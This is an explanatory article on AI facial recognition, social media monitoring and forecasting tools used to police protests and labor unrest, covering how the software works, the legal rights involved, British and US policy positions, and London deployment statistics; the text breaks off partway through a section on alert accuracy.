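# AI tools for policing protest and labor unrest in democracies

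## What the tools do and how they reached protests and strikes

Police in democracies have long watched demonstrations, and employers have long watched workers who try to form unions. They now use software for some of this. Facial recognition can identify people in a crowd, monitoring programs collect what people post online about a march or a strike, and forecasting models estimate where crime or unrest may occur next. Police use these tools to find wanted people, investigate violence and decide how many officers to send. The tools can also record who attended a lawful gathering, which is the source of much of the dispute about them.

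### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition software compares two pictures of faces and returns a score for how similar they are. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, divides the software into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator.

The detector finds a face in a photo or video frame, usually straightens and crops it, and shrinks it to a small square. Many systems use squares of 112 by 112 pixels, while a phone photo may measure 3,000 by 4,000. At the smaller size, pores, single hairs and often scars disappear. Human examiners look for these marks when they have to tell two similar people apart.

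The feature extractor is a neural network, a program that passes the image through many layers of weighted sums and produces a list of numbers, or vector, usually called a template. To set the weights, the developer runs the network on a very large collection of photos, each labeled with the person in it, and adjusts the weights until photos of the same person produce similar templates and photos of different people produce dissimilar ones. One person's templates have to stay similar despite changes in light, pose, expression and age. Early systems measured distances such as the width of the mouth, but the numbers in a modern template have no such plain meaning.

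The comparator treats each template as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Some developers measure the distance between the tips of two arrows, and others the angle between them. For templates a and b, a common version of the angle measure is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. For example, the three-number templates (3, 1, 2) and (3, 2, 2) score 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, while (3, 1, 2) and (−1, 3, 1) score 0.16. Real templates are far longer, but the arithmetic is the same.

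The resulting similarity score is a number on a scale the developer chooses, not a percentage or a probability. The National Academies list some scales that run from 0 to 1, some from 0 to 100 and one up to 19,000. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a British test of software for police searches, studied settings from 2,010 to 7,727. A low score does not prove that two photos show different people, since a blurred picture of the right person also scores low.

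Somebody therefore has to choose a match threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. Lowering it produces more matches with the wrong person but misses fewer people who are really there. Manufacturers generally suggest a value, and most systems let the police change it, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a case about police cameras in Cardiff.

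Unlocking a phone with facial recognition takes one comparison, between the face at the screen and the owner's template. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US legislators, calls this one-to-one matching. A police search for an unknown person uses one-to-many matching, in which the software compares one new template with every template in a collection. The collection may hold a few hundred faces or many millions.

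### Live, retrospective and handheld use

Live facial recognition compares the face of everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist, a set of images that the police force has picked for that operation. Police mount the cameras on a van or a pole. When the similarity score for a face exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alert and an officer compares the two pictures. If they seem to show the same person, officers nearby may stop and question that person.

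The watchlist is normally a small part of a much larger store of police photos. According to the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), it can include wanted people, suspects, missing or vulnerable people and those who pose a risk, and police destroy it after each operation. In the deployments the Court of Appeal examined, South Wales Police also listed people merely of possible interest for intelligence purposes.

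Part of that case arose from a protest. On March 27, 2018, the force ran live cameras at the entrance to an arms fair in a Cardiff arena while demonstrators gathered outside. It had prepared three watchlists. One held people arrested at the same event a year earlier, another held 347 people wanted on warrants, and the third held 161 suspects in offenses ranging from minor to very serious. Edward Bridges, the civil liberties campaigner who brought the case, was at the protest and said he was 25 to 30 meters from the camera van. The system immediately deleted the templates of people who matched nobody on the watchlists, but the force kept the ordinary video for 31 days.

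Two rates with different denominators describe how well such a system performs. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for police in England and Wales, defines the true recognition rate as the share of listed people passing the camera for whom the system correctly raises an alert. A system that flags nine out of ten listed people has a true recognition rate of 90 percent. The false alert rate is the number of people not on the list who trigger an alert, divided by everyone who passes. A system that wrongly flags one passer-by in a thousand has a false alert rate of 0.1 percent. Both rates count only faces inside the "zone of recognition", the part of the camera's view where the picture is sharp and large enough.

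In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator takes a face from existing images, such as security camera footage, a phone video, a doorbell camera or a social media post, and searches a database for it. In Britain the database consists mainly of photos that police take on arrest, and forces run more than 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, by the UK government's count. In other countries and with other vendors, the database may include driver's license photos or pictures copied from websites. Police can use the method on any gathering that someone filmed, even weeks later and without a camera of their own there. British forces used it after the riots of August 2024, which followed the killing of three girls in Southport.

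The output also differs from a live alert. According to the National Academies, investigators in criminal cases usually set no threshold, so the software returns the most similar faces, ranked by score, whether or not the person in the picture is in the database. A human reviewer must then decide whether any candidate is the right one. The National Physical Laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 candidates for its test, though it noted that lists in daily use may be shorter.

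With handheld facial recognition, an officer photographs one person with a phone and searches a database on the spot. British police call this operator-initiated facial recognition. The officer chooses whom to scan, usually gets a good picture, and can take another if not. The National Physical Laboratory assumed that the phone would show at most six possible matches. In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, has such an app, Mobile Fortify. It can collect a face image or fingerprints, and it sends the face image to a matching service that US border officials use to check travelers. The Congressional Research Service reports that ICE keeps each photograph for 15 years and does not have to let people opt out.

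### Cars, phones, posts and forecasts

Police often combine a face search with records of where cars and phones have been. A license plate reader photographs every passing plate and stores the number with the time and place. The Los Angeles Police Department had accumulated more than 320 million scans by 2020, according to ICNL's *Protesting in an Age of Government Surveillance* (2023), a briefing by a nonprofit legal center. If footage shows a demonstrator getting into a car, police can look up the plate's registered owner. Agencies have also bought phone location data from private companies and used "geofence" warrants, which order a company such as Google to hand over data on devices that were in a certain area at a certain time. A cell-site simulator imitates a phone tower to detect nearby phones directly.

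Social media monitoring software collects public posts and accounts at scale and sorts them for an agency or a company. The customer enters names, keywords, hashtags or an area on a map, and the program gathers the matching posts along with account names, times, photos, replies, follower lists and sometimes locations. It may present the results as a running feed, an alert when posts on one subject suddenly multiply, or a chart of which accounts interact. Newer products use language models to translate and summarize posts or to label their tone. Staff can then move the results into a file on one person. In 2020, according to ICNL, analysts at the US Department of Homeland Security compiled reports on people arrested at protests in Portland, Oregon, listing their friends, family and social media associates.

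Predictive policing software ranks places or people by estimated risk of future crime. The version for places uses the type, location and time of past crimes, and sometimes other data such as the weather or the calendar. It divides a map into small squares and ranks them by risk for the next shift, so commanders can send patrols to the top few. One common design uses methods from the study of earthquakes. Each square has a steady background risk, and every new burglary raises the estimate for that square and its neighbors by an amount that shrinks with time and distance. The version for people uses arrests, convictions, known associates and sometimes past victimization to produce a score or a ranked list. Both versions depend on police records, which reflect where officers patrolled as well as where crime occurred, so police activity prompted by one forecast can add records that influence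 the next.

Unrest forecasting applies similar statistics to protests, strikes and riots. A simple model might use the number of protests in a city each week, the volume of news and posts about a grievance, and price or unemployment figures to estimate the probability of at least one protest there the following week. Other systems search for announcements and extract the date, place and cause, so they mostly list planned events rather than forecast them. Researchers fit and check forecasting models against lists of past events, which they often compile from news reports. Lists compiled this way leave out small protests that no outlet covered, so the data can show no protest on days when one took place. Employers have comparable maps that rank stores or warehouses by the estimated likelihood of union activity.

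### From hired detectives to software

Surveillance of organized labor began long before these tools existed. The Pinkerton National Detective Agency started infiltrating American unions in the 1870s, according to Capital & Main's *Inside the Secretive World of Union Busting*, and companies also hired its agents as guards during strikes, most famously at the Carnegie steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania, in 1892. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 established a right to form unions but did not mention spying. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, decides case by case whether surveillance is out of the ordinary in a way that discourages workers from acting together. A manager may notice union activity that takes place in the open, but the board has found violations where employers watched staff through binoculars, or photographed them and monitored their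 phone calls in response to union activity.

Police built their own files during the twentieth century. Several large American cities had "red squads," units that kept records on radicals, unions and later civil rights groups. Under COINTELPRO, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) watched and tried to discredit organizations and activists it considered subversive, including Martin Luther King Jr. In London, the Metropolitan Police set up an undercover unit in 1968 to infiltrate protest groups. All this work relied on informers, photographs and paper, and the number of people a unit could follow depended on how many officers it had.

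Facial recognition developed separately and at first could not have helped them. In the mid-1960s Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues at the firm Panoramic Research had operators mark points on each photo by hand, and a computer compared 20 distances between the points. Takeo Kanade automated the marking in his 1973 doctoral thesis. Later methods used all the pixels in the face but still did badly when the light or the angle changed. In 2014 researchers at Facebook greatly improved accuracy by training a deep neural network on photos of 4,030 people, with 800 to 1,200 of each. Over the next decade most suppliers replaced their older techniques with deep neural networks.

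Meanwhile, American police had acquired other ways to collect and share data. After September 11, 2001, the United States set up fusion centers, where local, state and federal agencies pool intelligence. Miami-Dade police bought cell-site simulators to monitor protests at a trade summit in 2003. In the 2010s vendors sold US departments crime-forecasting programs and tools for searching social media posts by place and keyword, and the FBI flew a surveillance plane over Black Lives Matter demonstrations in 2015. British forces expanded their use of facial recognition from 2015, and South Wales Police scanned perhaps 500,000 faces at about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018. By mid-2026 every British force used the technology in some form, according to *Facial Recognition*, a guide by Liberty, the civil liberties group that supported Bridges in court.

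### The rights at stake

In the United States, the First Amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech or the right to assemble peaceably. It binds police and other public bodies but not private employers. It clearly covers a ban on a march. Surveillance raises a less direct problem, because people may give up lawful speech or assembly for fear of being watched or punished. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and can require police to get a warrant before they track someone's movements.

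Most European states, including the United Kingdom, are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Article 11 protects peaceful assembly and association, including the right to form and join trade unions. A state may restrict these rights only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for one of several listed aims, such as public safety or the prevention of disorder or crime. The *Guide on Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, describes peaceful assembly as one of the foundations of a democratic society. Article 11 also protects nonviolent roadblocks, although the court does not place them at the core of the right. Authorities must also take steps to avoid dissuading people from assembling, according to the Council of Europe's *Freedom of association*.

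Article 10 protects freedom of expression, and Article 8 protects respect for private life. Bridges at first invoked Articles 8, 10 and 11 but did not pursue the claims about expression and assembly, so the human rights argument in the Cardiff case was about privacy. The lower court held that the police interfere with private life as soon as they capture and process a person's facial data, even for a moment. They may do so only if the interference is justified.

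Workers also have rights against their employers. In the US, Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects organizing, collective bargaining and other joint action for "mutual aid or protection," and a separate clause, reproduced in the NLRB's *Boeing complaint*, preserves the right to strike. Workers without a union have these rights too. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with workers who had walked out of a non-union workplace because it was too cold, according to the NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike*. In Europe, Article 6 of the European Social Charter, a treaty on social rights, explicitly includes the right to strike. Kovács and Alekyan (2025) reproduce the text in *International standards and best practices on the rights of trade unions*.

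Convention 87 of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, has guaranteed freedom of association since 1948. It does not mention strikes, and employers' groups argued that it did not cover strikes. On May 21, 2026, the International Court of Justice advised by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike, according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026). The opinion is not binding, and the judges declined to define the content or limits of the right. The Associated Press (2026) counted 158 countries that have ratified the convention; the United States has not.

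## The main positions on police use

Few people in this debate object to police looking for someone wanted for a violent crime. They disagree about whether police may do it by scanning a demonstration, who should give permission, and how the tools affect everyone else there. Many of the clearest statements are British because many of these people responded to a consultation on a new law for police facial recognition, which the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, held between December 2025 and February 2026.

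### Leaving the decision to the police

London's Metropolitan Police holds that it can decide for itself when to use live facial recognition at a protest, under general police powers and its own published policy, though for years it chose not to. In September 2025 more than 110,000 people joined a march against immigration led by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson, and clashes injured 26 officers. Commissioner Mark Rowley said the force had not used the cameras because earlier marches by the same organizers had caused no significant trouble, so it had no intelligence to justify using them. He called the need for such intelligence "one of the safeguards," according to Biometric Update's *London police face questions after not deploying LFR at far-right rally*.

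The Metropolitan Police decided differently for another Robinson march on May 16, 2026, the first protest at which it used live facial recognition cameras. Deputy Assistant Commissioner James Harman explained why in a briefing three days earlier, published as *4,000 officers prepare for day of protest in central London*. He said intelligence indicated that some of the people likely to attend posed a threat to public safety, and that more than 50 suspects from the September violence remained unidentified. The cameras would be away from the route and the rally points, and the software would delete the data of unmatched passers-by within seconds.

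This approach is attractive because it singles people out. A commander who expects violence from a few people among thousands otherwise has blunter options, such as searching people in bulk, ordering groups to leave, arresting many at once or seeking a ban on the march. All of these fall mainly on people who have done nothing wrong. Harman said his plan as a whole could deal with the risk of serious disorder as effectively as a ban, but he did not offer the cameras as a substitute for the other powers. On the same day officers had dispersal orders, wider search powers and the power to make people remove face coverings, so in this case facial recognition was used in addition to the blunter measures.

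Harman also argued that protests can restrict other people's freedom. He said that many Jewish Londoners avoid the city center or hide signs of their religion on days of pro-Palestinian marches, and that Muslim Londoners change their plans when Robinson's supporters gather. On this view, police restraint also leaves some people less free.

The argument for using AI to search recorded footage is mostly that it saves staff time. After anti-immigrant riots in Dublin in November 2023, a team of eight Irish police staff had to work around the clock to go through 22,000 hours of video by hand. Drew Harris, the police commissioner at the time, told a parliamentary committee that this was "unfeasible and ineffective," Biometric Update reported.

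*Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), a Home Office paper, gives examples of police use that ministers might accept. Footage of a violent assault or serious criminal damage in a protest crowd might justify a facial recognition search. Using the technology before a protest might also be justifiable "if it helps to keep the event safe for the majority." The second example is much broader than the first because it covers use before anyone has committed an offense.

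Supporters add that the technology works and the public wants it. Rowley said in June 2026 that policing would fail if police could not "keep pace with criminals through technology," according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on November 4, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood called the technology "the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching." Two in three adults supported police use in the Home Office survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales. However, the results in the consultation paper concern crimes and vulnerable people, not protests.

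The Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy permits live facial recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and critical sites, and in places where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. Before each deployment, officers must weigh the effect on people's rights, including the risk of deterring lawful protest. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo challenged the policy in court, arguing that it leaves officers too much discretion. Thompson is a volunteer community worker whom police stopped after the system matched him to a picture of his brother, and Carlo directs the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. The High Court dismissed their claim on April 21, 2026, in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*. The judges found the policy clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, but they did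 not consider whether facial recognition is a good policing tool.

In the United States, the argument more often rests on what is already public. An officer may stand in a square and watch a march, and may read a post that anyone can read. Zach Laidlaw, a technology columnist, applied this argument to ICE, part of the Department of Homeland Security, in Blaze Media's *No, ICE isn't terrorizing innocent families with social media surveillance*. He was responding to a report in the Verge, a technology news site, that ICE had acquired monitoring software able to process up to 8 billion posts a day. He called social media "a public square" and wrote that people who post about their crimes have "supplied the evidence" themselves. In response to the charge that the software would target activists, he cited examples of violence, including a shooting at an ICE facility in Texas. Those examples justify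 looking for threats but do not address the worry that the software would target people who criticize the agency lawfully. A program that collects billions of posts also does something that no officer reading a single post could do.

### Requiring a specific law and an independent regulator

The Home Office concedes that the British rules are hard to follow. To understand why police may scan faces on the local high street, a resident of Croydon in south London would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the local force's own policy and assessments. People who want a specific law also object, more fundamentally, that the police write many of the detailed limits on their own power.

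William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, accepted in *Home Office Consultation* that facial recognition could contribute significantly to police work. He also wrote that it conflicts directly with fundamental rights, and that self-regulation and voluntary standards cannot protect those rights.

His remedy reverses the default. At present, police may use the technology as long as they respect general laws on privacy, equality and data protection. Under Webster's plan, certain activities would be an offense unless the user met conditions set out in a statute. Parliament took this approach to official surveillance in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The conditions would grow stricter with the risk:

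- For a low-risk activity, an organization would follow a code of practice and accept audits.
- For a medium-risk activity, it would also have to notify the regulator and show that the technology had a sound scientific basis.
- A high-risk activity would need the regulator's approval in advance.

The regulator could inspect police forces, order them to change their practice and, in serious cases, tell them to stop, with a court injunction as the last resort. Webster would limit intrusive tools to very serious offenses, partly to keep public support. The Home Office survey fits that reasoning, since 89 percent of respondents said murder justified live facial recognition and 56 percent said antisocial behavior did.

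Supporters of a statute mean different things by authorization. Webster would have the regulator assess types of technology rather than individual systems. Others want an independent body to approve every live deployment. Liberty's *Facial recognition consultation* (2026) proposes this for the uses it would tolerate, borrowing from the European Union's AI Act. The act requires police to get a binding decision from a judge or an independent authority before they use live facial recognition, although in an emergency they may start first and apply within 24 hours. In England and Wales, a police superintendent normally gives permission.

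Case-by-case approval would matter more at protests, because the disputed choices, such as who is on the watchlist and where the cameras are placed, differ from one march to the next. Lack of time would seldom be a good objection, since Harman said that planning for May 16 had taken months. A stronger objection is that an outsider knows less than the police about where crime happens. In April the High Court accepted the related point that specialist police judgment about crime hotspots guards against rigidity as well as arbitrariness.

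The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, takes a position closer to that of the police. Its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation* (2026) supports responsible use with effective safeguards and a continued central role for data protection law. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, wants a wider statute. JUSTICE (2026) proposed rules for every tool that police use to identify, monitor or profile individuals or groups, which could cover social media monitoring as well as cameras.

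The government has moved toward this camp. The Home Office promised a statute and an independent oversight body in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). Webster welcomed the plan on November 17 in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2026). He also asked what Parliament would put in the statute and what it would leave to a code of practice, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough resources.

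### Keeping the tools away from protests

Big Brother Watch objects to the scan itself, whatever happens to the data afterwards. In its submission to the Home Office, the group called it a fundamental principle that people need not identify themselves to police unless police suspect them of a crime (Big Brother Watch, 2026). Live facial recognition reverses this by checking everybody to find the few people police suspect. On May 14, two days before the London march, the group's head of research, Jake Hurfurt, said of protests that police can already detain anyone who uses violence, and that "treating everybody as a potential suspect" is reminiscent of authoritarian regimes (Big Brother Watch, 2026). His colleague Jasleen Chaggar warned of "a nation of suspects" in Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026).

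Protest makes the objection stronger because demonstrators in a large crowd have traditionally had some anonymity, which lets them support an unpopular cause without an employer, a relative or the police learning of it. Big Brother Watch argues that people may behave differently, or not express their views at all, if they know that police can identify them. The group applies this argument to recorded footage as well as live cameras, since police film demonstrations and can keep the video for decades. Wearing a mask may not help, because police have the power to order people to remove one.

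The group also worries about how later governments would use the same equipment. It cites Hungary, which passed a law allowing police to use facial recognition to identify people at LGBTQ+ events. For the same reason, it wants a British statute to name the offenses that justify live facial recognition. If the statute referred only to the length of the maximum sentence, a future government could extend facial recognition to more offenses by raising their maximum sentences.

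The police can reply that the system keeps no data on people who don't match anyone. An officer at a street corner with a sheet of photographs also looks at every face, and few people would say that the officer treats all of them as suspects. The comparison is limited because the officer does not take a biometric measurement of each passer-by, which the lower court in the Cardiff case said police must justify. Hurfurt's point about existing powers is also limited. Officers can detain a violent person they catch on the day, but that does not help them find the suspects from September 2025 who got away.

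Campaigners used to rely heavily on the argument that the software makes errors, especially ones that affect Black people more often. That argument weakens as the software improves. Statewatch, a group that monitors policing and civil liberties in Europe, acknowledges this in *England* (2026) after reviewing police figures from a trial in Croydon. It turns instead to wider concerns that David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, raised in 2020, including the effect on personal autonomy and democratic life.

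This argument can lead to the view that a perfectly accurate system would be worse, because it would remove any doubt about whether police can name everyone in a crowd. Big Brother Watch quotes a colonel in the French gendarmerie who described a system in which "identity checks would be permanent and universal." Better accuracy still spares people like Thompson a wrongful stop, so this view makes sense only for someone who considers the loss of anonymity a greater harm than the mistakes.

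The groups differ on how much to ban:

- Liberty would never allow facial recognition at protests. The Home Office had asked how police could use it there in a balanced way, and the group's answer was "We do not believe there is a way." Elsewhere it would accept live cameras as a compromise, for the most serious cases and with independent authorization.
- Big Brother Watch would ban live use altogether or, failing that, treat the EU's limits as the minimum. It would allow searches of recorded images only for sexual, violent, terrorism and burglary offenses.
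- Statewatch told the Home Office that the law should prohibit facial recognition in most cases.
- Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, includes live use, handheld use and any use at protests in its list of prohibitions.

Several of these groups also want an immediate halt. In June 2026, Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, called for the Metropolitan Police to pause its use of facial recognition until a law is in place (Foot, 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*). In August, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, and seven other organizations wrote to Nottinghamshire Police, which had called the technology "just another tool to fight crime." They argued that scanning everyone who walks past a camera is a major escalation that makes each of them a suspect by default (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire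 Police*).

### Protest as workers' leverage

Trade unions have a further reason to oppose these tools, which concerns power more than privacy. In *Workplace, public space* (Social Europe, June 2021), Oliver Roethig, who heads the service workers' union UNI Europa, and Diego Naranjo, then head of policy at the campaign network European Digital Rights, argue that individual employees have little influence over an employer. They gain it by bargaining, striking and marching together, which requires them to be seen.

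Roethig and Naranjo described several ways surveillance could interfere with protest. A company could use the security cameras outside its headquarters against staff who protest there, and software could mark some of them as "troublemakers." Police could use footage of a march to find its leaders quickly. Workers who fear for their jobs "may choose to stay put rather than become visible," even if the employer punishes no one. Their grievances would remain, and Roethig and Naranjo wrote that problems swept aside in industrial relations tend to come back later, often with much more serious consequences.

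They concluded that the EU should ban mass biometric surveillance by companies as well as by police, and that employers should have to negotiate the use of AI at work with unions. A law that covered only the police would still let private employers use this surveillance.

Some AI researchers add that tools that discourage protest would do more damage than they do now if AI systems could replace striking workers. A strike puts pressure on an employer because the employer needs the strikers. If AI could do their work, a walkout would cost the employer less, and workers would have to rely more on voting and public protest. Someone who accepts this might want strict limits even if police use the tools carefully today, because the limits would have to be in place before workers lost the power to demand them.

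This reasoning depends on AI reducing the need for workers across most of the economy. If AI removed some jobs and created others, workers could change jobs and keep their bargaining power. It also depends on the tools deterring ordinary marchers. If police used them only to arrest people who attack others, peaceful protest would keep its force and might gain public sympathy. Roethig and Naranjo wrote before ChatGPT existed and described what surveillance could do but did not measure its effects.

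### May AI companies refuse lawful government uses?

A related dispute is whether a company that makes an AI model may refuse to let a government use it for something the law allows. The question drew wide attention in 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out over limits on military use.

The argument against companies refusing to supply police is that companies are less accountable than governments. Voters can remove a government that abuses surveillance and judges can review its decisions, but nobody elects a company's executives. A firm that may withhold a lawful tool for good reasons may also withhold it for bad ones, such as protecting a violent movement its owners favor. Harman said of his own force that balancing protesters' rights against those of other communities was a task "for Parliament, not the police," and the same reasoning applies to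 software companies.

Defenders of refusal can appeal to freedom of contract. A company that declines to sell a service leaves the government free to pass laws, buy from a competitor or build its own system. They can add that "lawful" is sometimes a low standard, as a use can be legal simply because legislators have not yet considered it. British police, for example, began using live facial recognition under general powers, years before the government planned a specific law. A developer may also know that its model makes too many mistakes for the job.

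How much a company's refusal to serve police matters depends on the alternatives. If an agency can switch to a rival or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's control, the company has only declined to take part. If one company has the only model good enough, its refusal comes close to a veto over public policy. A government can read and reject a company's usage policy (the rules on what customers may do with the product) before signing a contract, so it has a stronger complaint if the company changes the rules or cuts off service once officers depend on the product.

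### The factual questions

Some of these disagreements are about values. Liberty, for example, would object to facial recognition at protests even if the software made no mistakes and led to many arrests. Much of the rest depends on five questions of fact.

- **Do the tools find wanted people?** Rowley and the Home Office say that they do. Statewatch compares the arrests with the millions of faces that police scan to make them.
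- **Do authorities turn them on lawful dissent?** Rowley describes a tool for particular places where intelligence suggests danger. Critics expect police and agencies to use it on organizers, peaceful marchers and people who film officers.
- **Do they keep people from protesting?** Hurfurt expects many people to stay silent. The Metropolitan Police says it weighs that risk before each deployment.
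- **Would job losses from AI feed unrest, and would governments answer with tighter control?** The argument about workers' leverage becomes much more urgent if the answer is yes.
- **Do the safeguards bind anyone?** Webster's plan needs a regulator that can really stop a police force. If forces, agencies and companies can ignore the rules when it suits them, the remaining choice is between trusting the police and banning the tools.

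## Does facial recognition find wanted people at protests?

London is the best place to test the police case for facial recognition, because the Metropolitan Police publishes a record of every live deployment. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the place, hours, watchlist size, match threshold, estimated number of faces, alerts and arrests for each one. Only one deployment listed up to October 16 appears to concern a protest, the Robinson march on May 16.

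### Three arrests near King's Cross

On the day of two rival protests in London, facial recognition cameras ran for 4 hours and 22 minutes at King's Cross. The software compared about 13,111 faces with a watchlist of 17,314 people, at a threshold of 0.64. It raised three alerts, none of them false, and officers made three arrests. All three people were wanted for failing to appear in court, and police linked none of them to either protest, according to Sky News' *Police share breakdown of 43 arrests made during two rival London protests*.

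That is a modest result for a deployment that the force had justified with intelligence about threats to public safety. According to a police statement quoted by LADbible, a British entertainment site, officers did arrest two men wanted over a serious assault in Birmingham as they arrived for the march. The force did not credit the cameras with those arrests.

The cameras could also have done little to find the unidentified suspects from the September 2025 march, since police had their pictures but not their names. The watchlist consists mainly of custody photos, and stills from security cameras are not accurate enough to use, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Harman had described "a specific watch list," but at 17,314 people it was about as long as the lists the force used on ordinary shopping streets that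 week, so it was probably the usual list of wanted people with few or no changes.

On Wednesday, April 15, an ordinary weekday, the force scanned about 26,300 faces at the same station, King's Cross, and made seven arrests, or one for every 3,800 faces. On the day of the march it made one for every 4,400. The difference is meaningless with so few arrests, but there is no sign that the protest drew an unusual number of wanted people past the cameras. Police estimated that about 60,000 people marched. The cameras were away from the route, so many marchers must never have passed them, and some of the people scanned were catching a train.

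Police did not use the cameras at the pro-Palestinian march, which 15,000 to 20,000 people attended on the other side of central London. In the Metropolitan Police briefing, Harman linked the cameras to intelligence about people going to Robinson's event and gave no separate reason for not using them at the other march. The force seems to decide based on whether it has intelligence of a threat, the test Rowley described after the September 2025 march. It gave the same answer when someone asked, in a freedom of information request, why it had used the cameras at the Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Black Caribbean culture, but not at Robinson's rally a few weeks later.

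The test leaves much to police judgment, and outsiders cannot see the intelligence police rely on. Harman said in the same briefing that the pro-Palestinian marches had routinely led to arrests for hate crimes and supporting terrorist organizations, on a scale that was "not normal" for peaceful protests. Another commander might have seen that as a reason to send cameras to both.

Soon the Metropolitan Police may not need to send a van. The force plans to have permanent cameras on Oxford Street from December 2026, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) in Crow's Nest, a daily newsletter on surveillance. The pro-Palestinian march on May 16 passed along Piccadilly, less than a mile away. When the force tried fixed cameras on lampposts in Croydon, staff switched them on only when officers were in the street to make arrests, according to Statewatch. If the force did the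 same on Oxford Street, police would still have to decide whether to switch the cameras on during a march.

### Faces scanned for each arrest

Critics often judge the cameras by how many people police scan for each arrest, but one widely repeated figure is wrong. The Guardian's *How does live facial recognition work* (2026) reported on May 3 that 1.7 million scans in London so far that year had led to 44 arrests, and Statewatch repeated the figure. The force's log shows more than 100 arrests in January alone and about 450 by around April 20, when its running total of faces reached 1.7 million, so the newspaper's number may be missing a digit. The log's entries for January to April add up to 1.94 million faces, 1,048 alerts and about 500 arrests.

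The force compiled the log itself, and it contains errors, such as misdated rows. The King's Cross row for May 16 also lists three arrests but no confirmed true alerts. However, Reuters watched a deployment in Victoria in May while another took place in Tottenham, and reported six arrests across the two, which matches the log's entries for May 11.

Results vary widely from place to place. Police in London made 1,010 arrests from 3.5 million scans in 2025, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. A £320,000 trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and led to no arrests (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

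| Place and period | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2025 | 3.5 million | 1,010 | 3,500 | South East Londoner |
| London, January to April 2026 | 1.94 million | about 500 | 3,900 | Metropolitan Police |
| King's Cross, May 16, 2026 | 13,111 | 3 | 4,400 | Metropolitan Police |
| Notting Hill area, August 30 and 31, 2026 | 293,000 | 129 | 2,300 | Metropolitan Police |
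| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | 18,800 | The Guardian |
| South Wales, January to March 2026 | 230,000 | 5 | 46,000 | The Guardian |
| British Grand Prix, since 2023 | nearly 1 million | 0 | none made | The Guardian |
| London rail police trial | over 500,000 | 0 | none made | Liang |

According to ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026), a National Physical Laboratory evaluation of 22 Essex deployments found 57 arrests from about 353,000 faces, or one arrest for every 6,200 faces. The article also contains the mistaken London figure, so its Essex total needs some caution.

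These ratios depend mostly on how many wanted people walk past, and only partly on how good the software is. In 2025, police scanning crowds in tourist areas of Westminster, such as Piccadilly Circus and Covent Garden, made 147 arrests from more than a million faces, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. That is about half the rate for London as a whole. Many of London's marches pass through these streets.

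The figures for August 30 and 31 are the strongest evidence that the cameras can work in a large crowd. The dates and places match the Notting Hill Carnival, although the carnival's name does not appear in the log. Cameras at four sites raised 221 alerts over the two days, one of them false, and officers made an arrest about every 33 minutes of camera time. However, the carnival is not a protest, and the cameras ran for eight or nine hours a day at entrances that many visitors had to use.

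Supporters also object that counting arrests treats them all as equally important. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on live facial recognition for the force and nationally, told Reuters that the cameras spotted a convicted pedophile walking hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl. He is now back in prison. Most people may think one arrest like that justifies many thousands of scans. But it justifies scanning a march only if such people are more likely to be there than on any busy street, and the King's Cross figures give no reason to think they are.

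### How often an alert is right

The chance that an alert is correct depends on four numbers: the wanted people who pass, everyone else who passes, the share of wanted people the software catches (the hit rate), and the false alert rate. The formula is

share of alerts that are right = (wanted × hit rate) / (wanted × hit rate + others × false alert rate)

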